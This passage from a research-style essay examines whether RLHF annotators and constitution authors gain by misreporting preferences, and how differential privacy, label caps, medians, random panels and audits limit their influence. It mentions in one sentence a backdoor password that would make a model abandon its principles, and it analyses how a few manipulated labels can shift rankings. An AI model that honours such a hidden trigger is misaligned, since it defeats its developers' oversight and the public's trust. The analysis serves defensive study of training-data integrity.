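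If honest choices are noisy, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, annotators can also misstate how strong their preferences are. Exaggerating more always benefits them more, so no report is the best one. The brevity annotator in the running example honestly picks b in 56% of comparisons with a. Picking b every time raises her share for b by 44 percentage points. If she contributes half of the labels, the chance of b rises by 22 points and she gains 0.055. If she contributes a thousandth of the labels, she gains about 0.0001.

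It is debatable whether this is a lie. Developers ask annotators to pick the answer they prefer, and someone who prefers b and picks it every time has followed that instruction. In the model, though, she has misreported, because her consistency makes a mild preference look strong. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the gap between RLHF and the strategyproof vote shrinks exponentially as annotators become more decisive. But the vote does not account for how much each person has at stake.

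Some reward models give each annotator a "rationality" parameter that measures how closely her choices follow the shared scores. This could make exaggeration more valuable, because an annotator who answers more decisively may look more rational, and the fitting procedure would then give her labels more weight.

### How hard the developer optimises

The Borda count and the issue-by-issue vote describe two ways of using the same fitted scores. Under the Borda count the developer takes the top-ranked response, while under the issue-by-issue vote the model chooses responses in proportion to their predicted chance of winning. Ordinary training can fall anywhere between the two, depending on β, which sets how strongly the developer pushes towards high scores.

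Suppose a and b start out equally likely, the pooled comparisons split exactly evenly between them, and the optimisation works perfectly. With β = 1, the model's chance of choosing b equals b's share of the comparisons. One brevity annotator now switches from picking b 56% of the time to picking it every time:

| β | Rise in the chance of b, 1,000 annotators | Her gain, 1,000 annotators | Her gain, 100,000 annotators |
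|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| 50 | 0.022 | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.001 |

Near an even split, a β of 50 multiplies her influence by about 50. For any β of 1 or more, her influence is greatest at an even split, so with two responses it is never more than β times the change she makes in the pooled share. The large-population argument therefore works for this kind of training, as long as the number of annotators is much larger than β. If the developer takes the higher-scoring response, β is in effect infinite, and the argument fails at a near-tie, as it did under the adding-up rule.

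The table assumes that every annotator labels the question. If only a few do, as with the answers in Icelandic, each has far more influence.

### How few votes change a ranking?

Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. It ranks the models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how many votes someone would have to delete to change which model ranks first. They estimated how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models' scores, deleted the votes that contribute most, and refitted the scores to check whether the order had changed.

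| Ranking | Votes or games deleted | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Deleting two votes from Chatbot Arena swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. Both had been in many comparisons, so a shortage of votes doesn't explain the swap. In each deleted vote, one of the two versions had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other.

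A loss of this kind moves a score further than a loss to a close rival, because the fitted scores gave it a lower probability. It is the real-world counterpart of burying x beneath the weak responses. Wojtowicz and colleagues find a similar pattern when they calculate how welfare changes if training gives slightly more weight to one annotator's answers to one question. The effect is proportional to the gap between how often the annotator would choose a response and how often the trained model does, so the extra weight has no effect if she already agrees with the model and the largest effect if she disagrees sharply.

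MT-bench was far more robust. Its expert judges compared only six models, on 80 questions written to tell models apart. Huang and colleagues suggest that the expert judges and carefully designed questions explain the difference. If they are right, developers who train on expert feedback would have less to worry about, at least from noise.

These figures overstate what a liar could do in one respect, because Huang and colleagues used hindsight to pick the worst possible votes to lose, while a liar has to act before she knows which votes will matter. But they also understate it, because a liar can reverse a vote, which has roughly twice the effect of withholding one. A single user could also easily cast two votes.

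A ranking can change easily while the quality of the top-ranked model barely changes. If two versions of GPT-4 have almost equal scores, a tiny shift in those scores can change which one ranks first, but a user who gets the second-best version instead of the best will barely notice. If a reward model's scores for two answers shift by a similarly small amount, the effect on the trained model depends on β.

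Reward models also differ from leaderboards in that they must generalise to answers no annotator has seen, whereas a leaderboard only fits one score for each of a few dozen models, using a great many votes per score. An odd label may have little effect on a reward model if there are thousands of similar comparisons, but if it is the only evidence about an unusual kind of prompt, it may affect the score of every answer of that kind. We can't tell from the leaderboard results which case is more common.

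Researchers can measure the effect of feedback on a reward model directly with an influence function, which estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less, without retraining it. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, reduce the computation enough to make this practical for reward models based on large language models and for large preference datasets. They use it to detect common biases in annotators' labels and to help annotators bring their judgements closer to experts'. To estimate g, a developer could add up the influence of everything one annotator submitted, but she would still have to work out how the altered reward model changes the final model's behaviour and how much the annotator cares about that change.

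*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines ratings of how harmful various prompts are. With only a few ratings per prompt, as is typical of RLHF, removing the annotators who answered most inconsistently reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This meant removing a whole group of annotators, and the paper leaves open whether doing so would improve a reward model. But if the majority changes that easily on nearly a fifth of prompts, near-ties on individual prompts are probably common, even in projects with thousands of annotators.

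## Is the privacy used in model training strong enough to matter?

Developers can make preference training private in two main ways. They can flip some labels at random before training, or add noise during training.

### Flipping labels and adding noise

Flipping labels is a form of randomized response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 to get honest answers to sensitive survey questions. Each label stays the same with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and flips otherwise. At ε = 1, 73% of labels stay the same, and at ε = 0.1 only 52.5% do. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023) applied this kind of protection to the comparisons that train a reward model.

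The developer knows how often labels flip, so she can correct for it. Suppose annotators prefer b to a in 60% of comparisons. At ε = 0.1, b gets only about 50.5% of the randomized labels, and the developer recovers the 60% by multiplying the distance from 50% by 20. This also multiplies the random error by 20, so she needs far more labels to be equally sure of the result.

The usual way to add noise during training is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Training changes a model in many small steps, and at each step, every example in a batch contributes an adjustment to the model. DP-SGD shrinks, or "clips", any adjustment that exceeds a fixed size, averages the adjustments, and adds enough random noise to hide any single one. The result satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, the version with a small extra allowance δ.

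### Who controls the noise?

With DP-SGD, annotators give the developer their real labels and trust it to add the noise, whereas randomized response can run on an annotator's own device and flip labels before the developer sees them. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, study this second approach, called local privacy, because some annotators may be unwilling or legally unable to share their raw feedback.

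Local privacy protects annotators from the developer, but the argument about lying requires protecting the developer from annotators. An annotator who controls the random flipping of her labels can skip it and send whatever label she likes. At ε = 0.1, the developer still multiplies by 20 to correct for flips, so a false label that skips the randomizer moves the developer's estimate 20 times as far as one that goes through it does on average.

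Weng, He and Zhou (2026) prove a more general version of this in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*. Their upper bound on the damage from an adversary who corrupts some labels is larger by a factor of (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1), or 1/g, if the corruption happens after randomization rather than before. The factor is about 4 at ε = 0.5 and 20 at ε = 0.1, so stronger privacy makes bypassing the randomizer more rewarding. The cap on gains from lying therefore holds only if the developer, or someone else the annotator can't influence, controls the noise.

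### One label or one person?

An annotator who wants to change the model can lie in every label she supplies. A label-level guarantee limits the effect of changing one label, while an annotator-level guarantee limits the effect of changing everything she reports.

If an annotator changes her labels one at a time, each change can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to e^ε. If she changes 500 labels, their combined effect can reach a factor of e^(500ε), so a guarantee of ε = 0.1 per label becomes ε = 50 for all 500.

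| Labels from one annotator | Her ε, at 0.1 per label | Cap on her gain, g |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.76 |
| 80 | 8 | 0.999 |
| 500 | 50 | practically 1 |

A cap of 1 rules nothing out, but her actual influence may be far smaller. Suppose her 500 labels all favour a and she reverses them. After randomization at ε = 0.1, the expected number of her labels that favour b rises from about 238 to 262, with a standard deviation of about 11 in each case. The reversal can change the probability of an outcome by at most about 0.74, whatever the developer does with the randomized labels.

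Other people's labels can hide hers too. If 1,000 annotators each compare a and b 500 times, and the developer uses only the totals, the random variation in those totals is about 350 labels. Reversing all 500 of her labels then changes the probability of any outcome by at most 0.03. But if she is the only person who labels answers in Icelandic, nobody else's labels hide hers, and the limit for those answers is 0.74 again.

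We can apply this to a brevity annotator, who honestly picks b over a 56% of the time. Suppose the 1,000 annotators split evenly on average and the developer chooses the response with more labels. If the brevity annotator picks b every time, she raises b's chance of winning from 50% to 74% without privacy and gains 0.06. With randomized labels at ε = 0.1, she raises it only to 51.2% and gains 0.003. So label-level noise can remove most of the gain even where the formal guarantee for her is too weak to be useful.

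This works because the developer picks a single winner. If the model instead chooses b as often as the corrected labels favour it, the correction fully restores her average influence, so the noise doesn't reduce her expected gain, which was only about 0.0001 even without noise.

### What recent papers report

*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The paper shows that reversing a label changes that example's push on the model only along one line, towards one response or the other. Its method, PrivDPO, therefore adds randomness only along that line. At ε = 1, PrivDPO pushes the model harder than usual towards the preferred response 73% of the time and pushes it away 27% of the time. The average push is the same as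 in ordinary DPO.

They tested it on conversations in which people had chosen between two responses. At ε = 1, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters favoured the response people preferred in 63.6% of test comparisons, against 64.8% after ordinary DPO. DP-SGD reached only 55% at ε = 16 and took six times as long as ordinary DPO. DP-SGD protects the prompt and both responses as well as the label, so it adds noise to hide text that may already be public.

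Protecting only the label is enough for the incentive argument if the developer supplies the prompts and responses. A chatbot user who writes her own prompts can also influence the model through what she asks, so protecting only her labels isn't enough.

Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, trained models to predict a population's typical answers to the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion and politics. Their best result with randomized response came at ε = 16. With four possible answers, randomized response at that ε would change about one label in three million. They trained on only 1,500 labels, so the training was almost certainly identical to training without privacy. They concede that their guarantees offer "only limited practical protection at large values" of ε.

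The table shows results from these papers and the cap g that each ε implies for the unit it protects. "Win rate" is how often a judge preferred the trained model's responses to the alternative.

| Paper and method | Unit protected | ε | Result with privacy | Result without privacy | g for that unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, PrivDPO | one label | 0.5 | 59.4% accuracy | 64.8% | 0.24 |
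| Jiang and colleagues, PrivDPO | one label | 1 | 63.6% accuracy | 64.8% | 0.46 |
| Jiang and colleagues, DP-SGD | one example, including its text | 16 | 55% accuracy | 64% | practically 1 |
| Wu and colleagues, randomized response | one label | 0.1 | 53.0% win rate | 70.4% | 0.05 |
| Wu and colleagues, randomized response | one label | 0.5 | 55.4% win rate | 70.4% | 0.24 |
| Wu and colleagues, randomized response | one label | 2 | 60.7% win rate | 70.4% | 0.76 |
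| Weng and colleagues, randomized response | one label | 0.5 | 61–62% win rate | no comparison | 0.24 |
| Qi and colleagues, randomized response | one label | 16 | error of 0.089 | 0.092 | practically 1 |
| Qi and colleagues, exponential mechanism | one label | 32 | error of 0.129 | 0.092 | practically 1 |
| Qi and colleagues, DP-SGD | one example | 513 | error of 0.145 | 0.092 | practically 1 |

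These accuracy losses are rough estimates. Wu and colleagues compare their private method with ordinary DPO, which trains the model differently, so privacy may not explain the whole gap. Jiang and colleagues report most results from a single training run, and their accuracy varies by about one percentage point between runs, so the loss at ε = 1 could be partly due to chance.

Even so, PrivDPO shows that label-level privacy can come with little loss in model performance. But for an annotator who supplies 500 labels, g is almost 1 in every row, including the one with ε = 0.1. Jiang et al. and Qi et al. both leave protecting all of a person's data to future work.

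Labels can also influence the model without privacy protection. Developers often fine-tune a model on the preferred responses before preference training, and Jiang and colleagues point out that this step reveals which responses people preferred. They avoid this by training equally on both responses in each pair. Both Wu and colleagues and Weng and colleagues start from models fine-tuned on preferred responses, so some information about the labels seems to have reached those models without noise.

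Researchers have also pretrained language models privately, though Jiang and colleagues say this work has mainly involved models with around 1 billion parameters. Private pretraining protects the text used at that stage, but it doesn't limit the influence of annotators whose feedback comes later.

An experiment by Jiang and colleagues gives some evidence of how much individual labels affect a model in practice. They used trained models to guess which of two responses people had preferred. Ordinary DPO improved these guesses by 9.8 percentage points more on comparisons from the training data than on new ones. With PrivDPO at ε = 0.5, the difference was 0.01 points. So labels can clearly affect how a model trained with ordinary DPO treats the responses they refer to, but an annotator gains from that only if she cares about those prompts or similar ones.

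### What would a smaller ε cost?

Wu and colleagues show that randomized response reduces the useful number of labels from n to

((e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1))² · n,

which is g²n. They also prove that when annotators randomize their own labels and ε is small, no method can improve on this by more than roughly a constant factor. They trained on 38,821 comparisons, and their formula gives the following costs at that scale:

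| ε per label | g for one label | Unflipped labels that 38,821 randomized ones are worth | Randomized labels needed to match 38,821 unflipped ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.76 | 22,500 | 67,000 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 8,300 | 182,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 2,300 | 647,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 97 | 15.6 million |

At ε = 0.1, the whole dataset is worth 97 ordinary labels. This probably explains why the model's win rate at that ε was 53.0%, no better than the 53.8% it had before preference training.

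If each person supplies only one label, the label-level guarantee also holds at the annotator level, and the last column gives the number of annotators the developer would need. Capping each person's gain at g = 0.05 would require 15.6 million annotators, and even a cap of 0.46 would require 182,000.

Giving the same guarantee to annotators who each supply many labels is even harder. With 500 labels per person, an annotator-level ε of 0.1 allows an ε of 0.0002 per label. Randomized response then leaves 50.005% of labels unchanged and flips the rest, so the developer needs about 100 million times as many labels as she would without privacy.

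*Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for reward models. It shows that, for a fixed number of annotators and a small annotator-level ε, its bound on the error of randomized response grows with the square root of the number of labels per annotator. Collecting 100 times as many labels from each annotator makes the bound ten times larger, because the method has to randomize each label more.

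The running example shows the same effect. Suppose 500 brevity annotators and 500 caution annotators each compare a and b 500 times, and honest annotators pick a in 53% of these comparisons. With ε = 0.1 per label, a gets more of the randomized labels than b about 98% of the time. With ε = 0.1 per annotator, this happens only 50.2% of the time, which is barely better than chance.

### Averaging each person's labels

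A developer who sees the real labels can do much better. She can convert each annotator's 500 comparisons into a share for a and a share for b, so that each annotator counts once however many labels they supply. In the same group, the shares add up to about 530 for a and 470 for b. If she then uses the exponential mechanism with an annotator-level ε of 0.1, which gives a guarantee as strong as before, it selects a 95% of the time instead of about half the time.

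Zhang and colleagues use a similar idea to train a reward model. They average the gradients from each annotator's labels, remove outliers, and add just enough noise to hide any one person's average. This takes little noise if the averages are close together. Their bound on the error falls as each person supplies more labels. For 1,000 annotators with 500 labels each and a reward model with ten features, the bound for randomized response is about 5,000 times larger than theirs, ignoring constants.

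They also prove a lower limit on the error of any method that is private at the annotator level. The privacy term in their own error bound exceeds this limit by a factor equal to the number of features, so a better method could exist, especially for reward models with many features.

However, Zhang and colleagues assume that all labels come from one shared set of preferences, so each annotator's average gets closer to everyone else's as she supplies more labels. If annotators want different things, their averages stay apart no matter how many labels they supply, and the developer has to add more noise or treat more people as outliers. Removing outliers may stop some liars, but it may also exclude honest people with unusual preferences.

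The running example is also easier than training a real model because it involves a single choice. If the developer divided the same ε equally among 100 such choices, a would win each only about 51% of the time. She would need 100,000 annotators instead of 1,000 to get back to 95%.

### Caps, clipping and medians

A developer who can't use a small annotator-level ε can still cap the number of labels each person supplies. The large-population argument requires each annotator to supply only a small share of the data, and having many annotators doesn't guarantee that.

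Suppose a developer hires 1,000 annotators and pushes the model towards high scores with a β of 50. As before, the pooled comparisons between a and b split evenly, and one brevity annotator starts picking b every time. If everyone supplies 100 labels, she gains about 0.005. If she supplies 5,000 labels and the others still supply 100 each, she has nearly 5% of the data and gains about 0.12. A cap of 100 labels per person brings her gain back to about 0.005 without adding noise, but the developer has to hire 49 more people to replace the lost labels.

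Clipping limits the strength of a report, so an annotator can't gain influence by reporting extreme weights such as (1, −1000). It doesn't limit the number of reports, but in training the developer can clip the combined effect of each annotator's labels, so that nobody gains influence just by supplying more of them.

Without noise, though, neither measure guarantees a small g. Clipping limits how far a report can move one training step, but later steps build on earlier ones, so a small early change can grow. And if the developer picks a single winner, one annotator can decide a near-tie, however small her share of the labels.

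Qi and colleagues point out that changing one of n answers can move the mean by at most 1/n of the scale, but can move the median from one end of the scale to the other. Suppose 11 annotators say how cautious a chatbot should be, from 0 to 10. Six say 10 and five say 0, so the median is 10. If one of the six says 0 instead, the median drops to 0.

She has as much influence as anyone could have, but using it has left her worse off. Someone who wants a caution level of 6 also cannot pull the median towards 6 by exaggerating. If the median is above 6 when she reports honestly, a lower report leaves it unchanged, and a higher one either leaves it unchanged or moves it further from 6. So a median can remove the gain from lying without making influence small, as long as each person wants the result as close as possible to her own ideal. The pessimistic median method uses the same property.

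Medians are therefore a good choice for a developer who mainly wants honest reports, but they are awkward if she also wants privacy, because hiding one person's effect on a median may take a lot of noise. In their survey experiments, Qi and colleagues still got lower errors with medians than with means at the same ε, but the values of ε that worked best were too large to limit anyone's influence.

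Label caps and annotator-level privacy also require the developer to know which labels come from the same person. Someone with 20 accounts can supply 20 times as many labels as the cap allows. An ε of 0.1 per account also becomes 2 for her, which raises the upper bound on her gain from 0.05 to 0.76.

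## What happens with small expert panels and the authors of a constitution?

Some feedback comes from only a few people, as when a developer might ask 20 doctors to judge medical answers or have one employee draft the principles from which a model learns. Annotator-level privacy can still limit what each person gains by lying, but in a small group it also leaves the whole group with almost no influence on the trained model.

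### Why privacy fails for a small panel

The effects of changed reports multiply, as they did for one annotator's labels. If all n experts on a panel change their reports, the probability of any outcome changes by a factor of at most

e^(nε).

Pai and Roth give this formula for any number of people who change their reports, and count it as an advantage because it limits what a group of liars can achieve. In a small panel, the same limit applies to honest experts acting together.

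With 20 doctors and ε = 0.05, no doctor can gain more than 0.025 by lying, but even changing all 20 reports can multiply an outcome's probability by at most e^1, or about 2.7. Suppose the rule treats two options, a and b, alike, and let p be the probability that a unanimous panel gets its choice. Switching all 20 reports from b to a raises the probability of a from 1 − p to p, so p can be at most 2.7 times 1 − p, which limits it to 73%. If every doctor values a at 1 and b at 0, the exponential mechanism picks a only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

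In the running example, 4 brevity annotators and 4 caution annotators give a total of 4 for a and 3 for b. At ε = 0.1, the exponential mechanism picks a with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−0.1 × 1 / 2)) = 0.51.

So the developer would have done nearly as well without the annotators. The table shows how this changes with the size of the group, with ε still at 0.1. In the third column, everyone values the same option at 1 and the other at 0.

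| Annotators | Limit on the whole group's effect, e^(nε) | Chance that a unanimous group gets its choice | Chance of a with half of each type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.2 | 60% | 51% |
| 20 | 7.4 | 73% | 53% |
| 40 | 55 | 88% | 56% |
| 100 | 22,000 | 99% | 65% |
| 600 | about 10²⁶ | more than 99.9% | 98% |

To pick a 95% of the time with 8 annotators, the developer needs an ε of about 5.9, which gives g = 0.99.

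The large-population argument doesn't help either. With 4 annotators of each type, the adding-up rule picks a, and one liar gains nothing because she removes only half a point from a one-point lead. But with 5 brevity annotators and 3 caution annotators, a leads by only a quarter of a point, so a single lie makes b win and the liar gains 1/4. If a brevity annotator thinks each of the other seven is equally likely to be of either type, she has a 27% chance of being in that 5–3 group, and her expected gain from lying is 0.07. The expected gain was practically zero among 1,001 annotators with the same odds. Members of an expert panel may also know one another's views well enough to do better than guess.

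Nissim and colleagues note that their method needs a large population, while methods from research on "virtual implementation" can come arbitrarily close to a desired rule even in small groups. Those methods rely on weaker standards of honest behaviour, for example that people are honest if they expect others to be. They also work only for rules that already give people no reason to lie, so they can't fix a rule that rewards exaggeration.

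### How many people answer each question?

The size of a real annotator pool can be misleading. For *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) collected judgements about when an AI agent reveals too much of someone's personal information. They kept 3,516 annotations from 599 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. If all 599 had compared a and b, with half of them of each type, the exponential mechanism at ε = 0.1 would have picked a about 98% of the time.

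Each training item in PrivacyAlign has only 2 to 6 annotators, averaging 2.47. A typical annotator supplied about 0.2% of all the annotations but about 40% of those on any item she judged. With three annotators on an item and an annotator-level ε of 0.1, the mechanism would follow even a unanimous verdict only 54% of the time.

One of the paper's training methods relies directly on these few people. An AI judge scores the agent's new responses to a prompt using the annotations and written explanations that people gave for two earlier responses to the same prompt. If there are only two annotators, each wrote half of the guidance. The other method trains a reward model on all the annotations together, which combines each person's view of one prompt with everyone else's views of similar prompts.

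An annotator in this project still has little to gain from lying. Each assignment gives her six items at random, so she can't choose the prompts she cares about. Those six are about half a percent of the 1,150 items used for training, and to influence the model more broadly she would need it to generalise from them in the direction she wants.

Some older pools were much smaller. In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with about 40 labelers. If all 40 had judged *a* and *b*, with 20 labelers of each type, the private mechanism would have picked *a* 56% of the time. A developer who needs heart surgeons or speakers of a rare language may struggle to find even 40.

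### Who writes a constitution?

A constitution is a written statement of principles or intended behaviour that a developer uses to train a model. In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, McMullan and Frazier (2026) count only two companies that publish one as a stand-alone document, Anthropic and OpenAI. Employees write most of the text, with some advice from outsiders.

Anthropic published the constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. According to the acknowledgements in *Claude's Constitution*, Amanda Askell wrote most of it, and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections and led the revision of an earlier draft. Three more people made significant contributions, and dozens of other employees and 17 named outside commenters gave feedback. Several Claude models also commented on drafts and in many cases supplied first-draft text. Anthropic expects to change the document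 in important ways and promises in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) to keep an up-to-date version on its website.

OpenAI's document is called the Model Spec. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the company writes it and sets the limits within which app developers, and then users, can direct the model. The company revises it often. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a major update that drew on outside feedback and the company's own research. The company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the version of 29 October 2026, which came ten weeks after the previous one and regroups the guidance around five values, such as honesty and faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI publishes a log of the changes and invites the public to comment.

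Both companies listen to outsiders, but neither document was decided by a vote. McMullan and Frazier point out that AI constitutions don't come from a democratic process, and that no independent body settles disputes about what they mean.

### One sentence and ten thousand labels

Unlike an annotator, who influences a model through the labels she supplies, someone who writes a constitution can influence labels she never sees. Anthropic gives its constitution to Claude, which uses it to write conversations and responses and to rank possible responses, all of which can become training data for later models. Joe Carlsmith (2026), speaking for himself in a talk at Yale Law School, said that automated processes guided by the constitution generate a lot of Anthropic's training data. McMullan and Frazier note that an edit to the constitution can therefore affect data generation, training and evaluation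 at once.

Label-level privacy doesn't stop such an author. Suppose she adds a sentence that tells the model to prefer brief answers, and this reverses 10,000 AI-generated labels from a to b. If the developer protects each label with randomized response at ε = 0.1, the formal guarantee for the whole sentence is ε = 1,000, which is too weak to meaningfully limit her influence. The noise doesn't hide the change in practice either. The expected number of these labels favouring b rises from about 4,750 to 5,250, while random flipping typically moves the count by only about 50.

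The developer could instead protect everything the author writes, but with a sole author, that means the whole constitution. With ε = 0.1 for the whole document, replacing a constitution that forbids brevity with one that demands it could raise the chance of a brief model only from 47.5% to 52.5%. The constitution would then have too little effect to be worth writing.

### Why a sole author has no reason to lie

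The brevity annotator lied to cancel the other annotator's report, but a sole author has no other report to cancel. If she cares only about brevity and writes a constitution with the weights (1, 0), the model picks her favourite from any set of behaviours. Adding a false dislike of caution could only make the model pick a behaviour she likes less.

In voting theory she is a dictator, and dictatorship is one of the few rules that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem allows to be strategyproof. Her g is exactly 0, even without noise or a large population. That doesn't guarantee a good result for everyone else. If she writes for 500 people of each type, the model does b, which is worth 375 in total, although a is worth 500.

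Two things can give an author a reason to write something other than what she wants. The first is imperfect training. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI's current models don't yet fully reflect the updated Spec. If a model starts at 2 on a 0-to-10 scale of caution, and training moves it only halfway to the level the constitution requests, an author who wants 5 should request 8. This wouldn't reduce anyone else's influence, but it would mislead readers of the published text about the model she wanted.

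The other is that a lead author works with colleagues. Suppose the lead author wants a caution level of 6, a colleague wants 3, and they usually split the difference. They settle on 4.5 if both are honest, but if the colleague claims to want 0, they settle on 3, which is what she wanted. This is the small-panel problem again, with two people and an informal rule. Differential privacy could stop the colleague from gaining only by making her comments nearly useless. A lead author who knows her well may discount what she says, or may ask for her reasons, which annotators who click on one of two answers never have to give.

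### Does the author speak for anyone else?

The more serious worry about a sole author is that she may not represent the people the model affects. Neither the privacy argument nor the large-population argument addresses this problem of delegation, because both assume that the right people are reporting and concern only whether they report honestly. An author can sincerely follow her own preferences and still serve other people badly. She can also mislead the public about whose preferences she followed, even though she has no reason to mislead the training process.

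Carlsmith says a very small number of people currently write these documents, and he considers several ways for others to have a say. One is to let users adjust the model. In the group with 500 of each type, if brevity users could choose b and caution users could choose a, the total would be 625, which is higher than if everyone had to share either behaviour. This works well for matters of taste like brevity, but not where one user's choice can harm other people. Claude's constitution has fixed prohibitions for such cases, including one on helping to build biological weapons.

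People who dislike one company's constitution can also use another company's model, but Carlsmith doubts that this competition is enough with only three or four leading developers. He trusts elected governments more than focus groups or experts, though he notes that even a fully engaged American democracy would leave out most of the people these models affect.

American law may also limit what a government can do. McMullan and Frazier argue that a law dictating the values in a constitution would probably conflict with the First Amendment, but they think a law that only requires companies to publish their constitutions would probably survive. The government can also decline to buy models that don't meet its specifications. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes that a public Council write constitutions and that some federal contracts require models trained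 on them. Companies could refuse those contracts and still sell other models to everyone else. If the Council had only a few members, they would face the same temptation to exaggerate as the two colleagues above.

### Medians for small groups

When people choose one point on a scale, taking the median can remove the gain from lying even in a panel of three, without the developer adding noise. If a third person who wants a level of 5 joined the two colleagues in the dispute, the median would be 5, and the colleague who wants 3 couldn't lower it by claiming to want 0.

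The median no longer works when the panel has to choose two points. Nissim and colleagues mention this difficulty for a planner who wants to place two facilities, such as schools, near their users. Suppose a developer releases two versions of a chatbot with different levels of caution, and each expert uses the version closer to her ideal. The developer picks the two levels that minimise the total distance between the experts' ideals and the versions they use. Four experts have ideals of 3, 6, 6 and 10.

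| | Versions released | Distance for the expert at 3 | True total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four are honest | 6 and 10 | 3 | 3 |
| The expert at 3 reports 1 | 1 and 6 | 2 | 6 |

The expert at 3 exaggerates so that she looks far enough from the others for the developer to give her a version of her own. This gets her closer to her ideal, while the expert at 10 goes from a perfect match to a distance of 4. Exactly truthful rules for two facilities exist, but Nissim and colleagues describe the problem as far from trivial. One such rule they cite guarantees only an expected total distance of at most four times the best possible.

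A committee could take the median of its members' preferred caution levels, though with five employees the result would still be one employee's view. Most of a constitution, such as its paragraphs about honesty, isn't a point on a scale and has no median. If the committee voted on many provisions separately, the results might also fit together badly, for the same reason that the pessimistic median method has trouble when a model's features are linked.

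### Larger panels and random ones

The obvious remedy, where possible, is to recruit more people. In the running example, with half of each type and an annotator-level ε of 0.1, the exponential mechanism needs about 470 annotators to pick option *a* 95% of the time. All of them must answer the same question, so covering many questions takes far more work than having two or three people look at each item.

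A developer who cares more about representation than about lying can use a much smaller panel if she draws it at random. Suppose the population is split evenly between the two types and everyone on the panel is honest. Under the adding-up rule, a random panel of 8 then picks *a* about 86% of the time, against roughly 51% for a typical panel of that size under the private mechanism. A random panel of 40 picks *a* about 98% of the time. So for small panels, unrepresentative draws do less harm than the noise that privacy requires.

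Random selection also makes it harder for people with an agenda to get onto the panel, but once there, each has as much influence on a random panel of 8 as on a hand-picked one. A developer could select the panel at random and also take the median of the panel's answers, where the question allows it.

People can also decline an invitation. If brevity people accept twice as often as caution people, they will make up about two thirds of the panel, and at that ratio a and b tie. The developer can correct for age or country, which she can observe, but a taste for brevity is harder to see in advance. A random draw from the public will also contain few heart surgeons, so for technical questions the developer must draw from a list of experts, and someone has to decide who belongs on it.

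### Publication, review and audit

Publishing a constitution lets people who didn't write it look for provisions that serve its authors. When OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. He found them similar in approach, but complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. One careful reader is enough for this kind of review, whereas the privacy argument requires hundreds of annotators.

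Carlsmith wants companies to publish the constitution of every model with significant use inside or outside the company, and to announce changes quickly. If Anthropic replaced its long document with an instruction to do whatever its chief executive says, people would notice and could protest. He accepts that a company might conceal the change, or that the protest might achieve nothing. Comments on a version already in force can improve only the next one. Anthropic showed drafts to outside commenters before publication, but it chose them itself.

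A reader also can't tell from Claude's constitution exactly how the model will behave, because it often asks the model to weigh several considerations and use its judgement. *Three ways to make Claude’s constitution better* argues that because the wording is deliberately vague, much depends on the training process, about which Anthropic has published little. Carlsmith agrees that the training data and methods leave open choices that the public can't supervise. His example is a backdoor, a secret password that would make the model drop its principles for whoever knows it, even if the published constitution were flawless.

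An auditor with access to the training process could have the model rank the same responses with and without a given sentence in the constitution, and count how many rankings change. This would show whether a harmless-looking sentence about tone also makes the model favour, say, the developer's own products. Repeating the test for every sentence would be expensive, and it could miss sentences that matter only in combination. The auditor would also have to check that the company used the same text and procedure in the real training run.

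An audit can check an annotator's effort more easily than her motive. Tamber and colleagues used an AI model to flag vague explanations, manually reviewed the annotators with many flags, and removed those whose work they confirmed was poor, along with all their annotations. This catches people who click at random. But an expert who wants to steer the model being trained can write a specific, well-argued explanation for her preferred answer, and on a panel of three, the reviewers may have nobody else qualified to contradict her.

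## What happens when annotators act as a group?

An annotator who can achieve little by exaggerating alone may achieve more by persuading or paying colleagues to exaggerate in the same direction, or by answering under several names.

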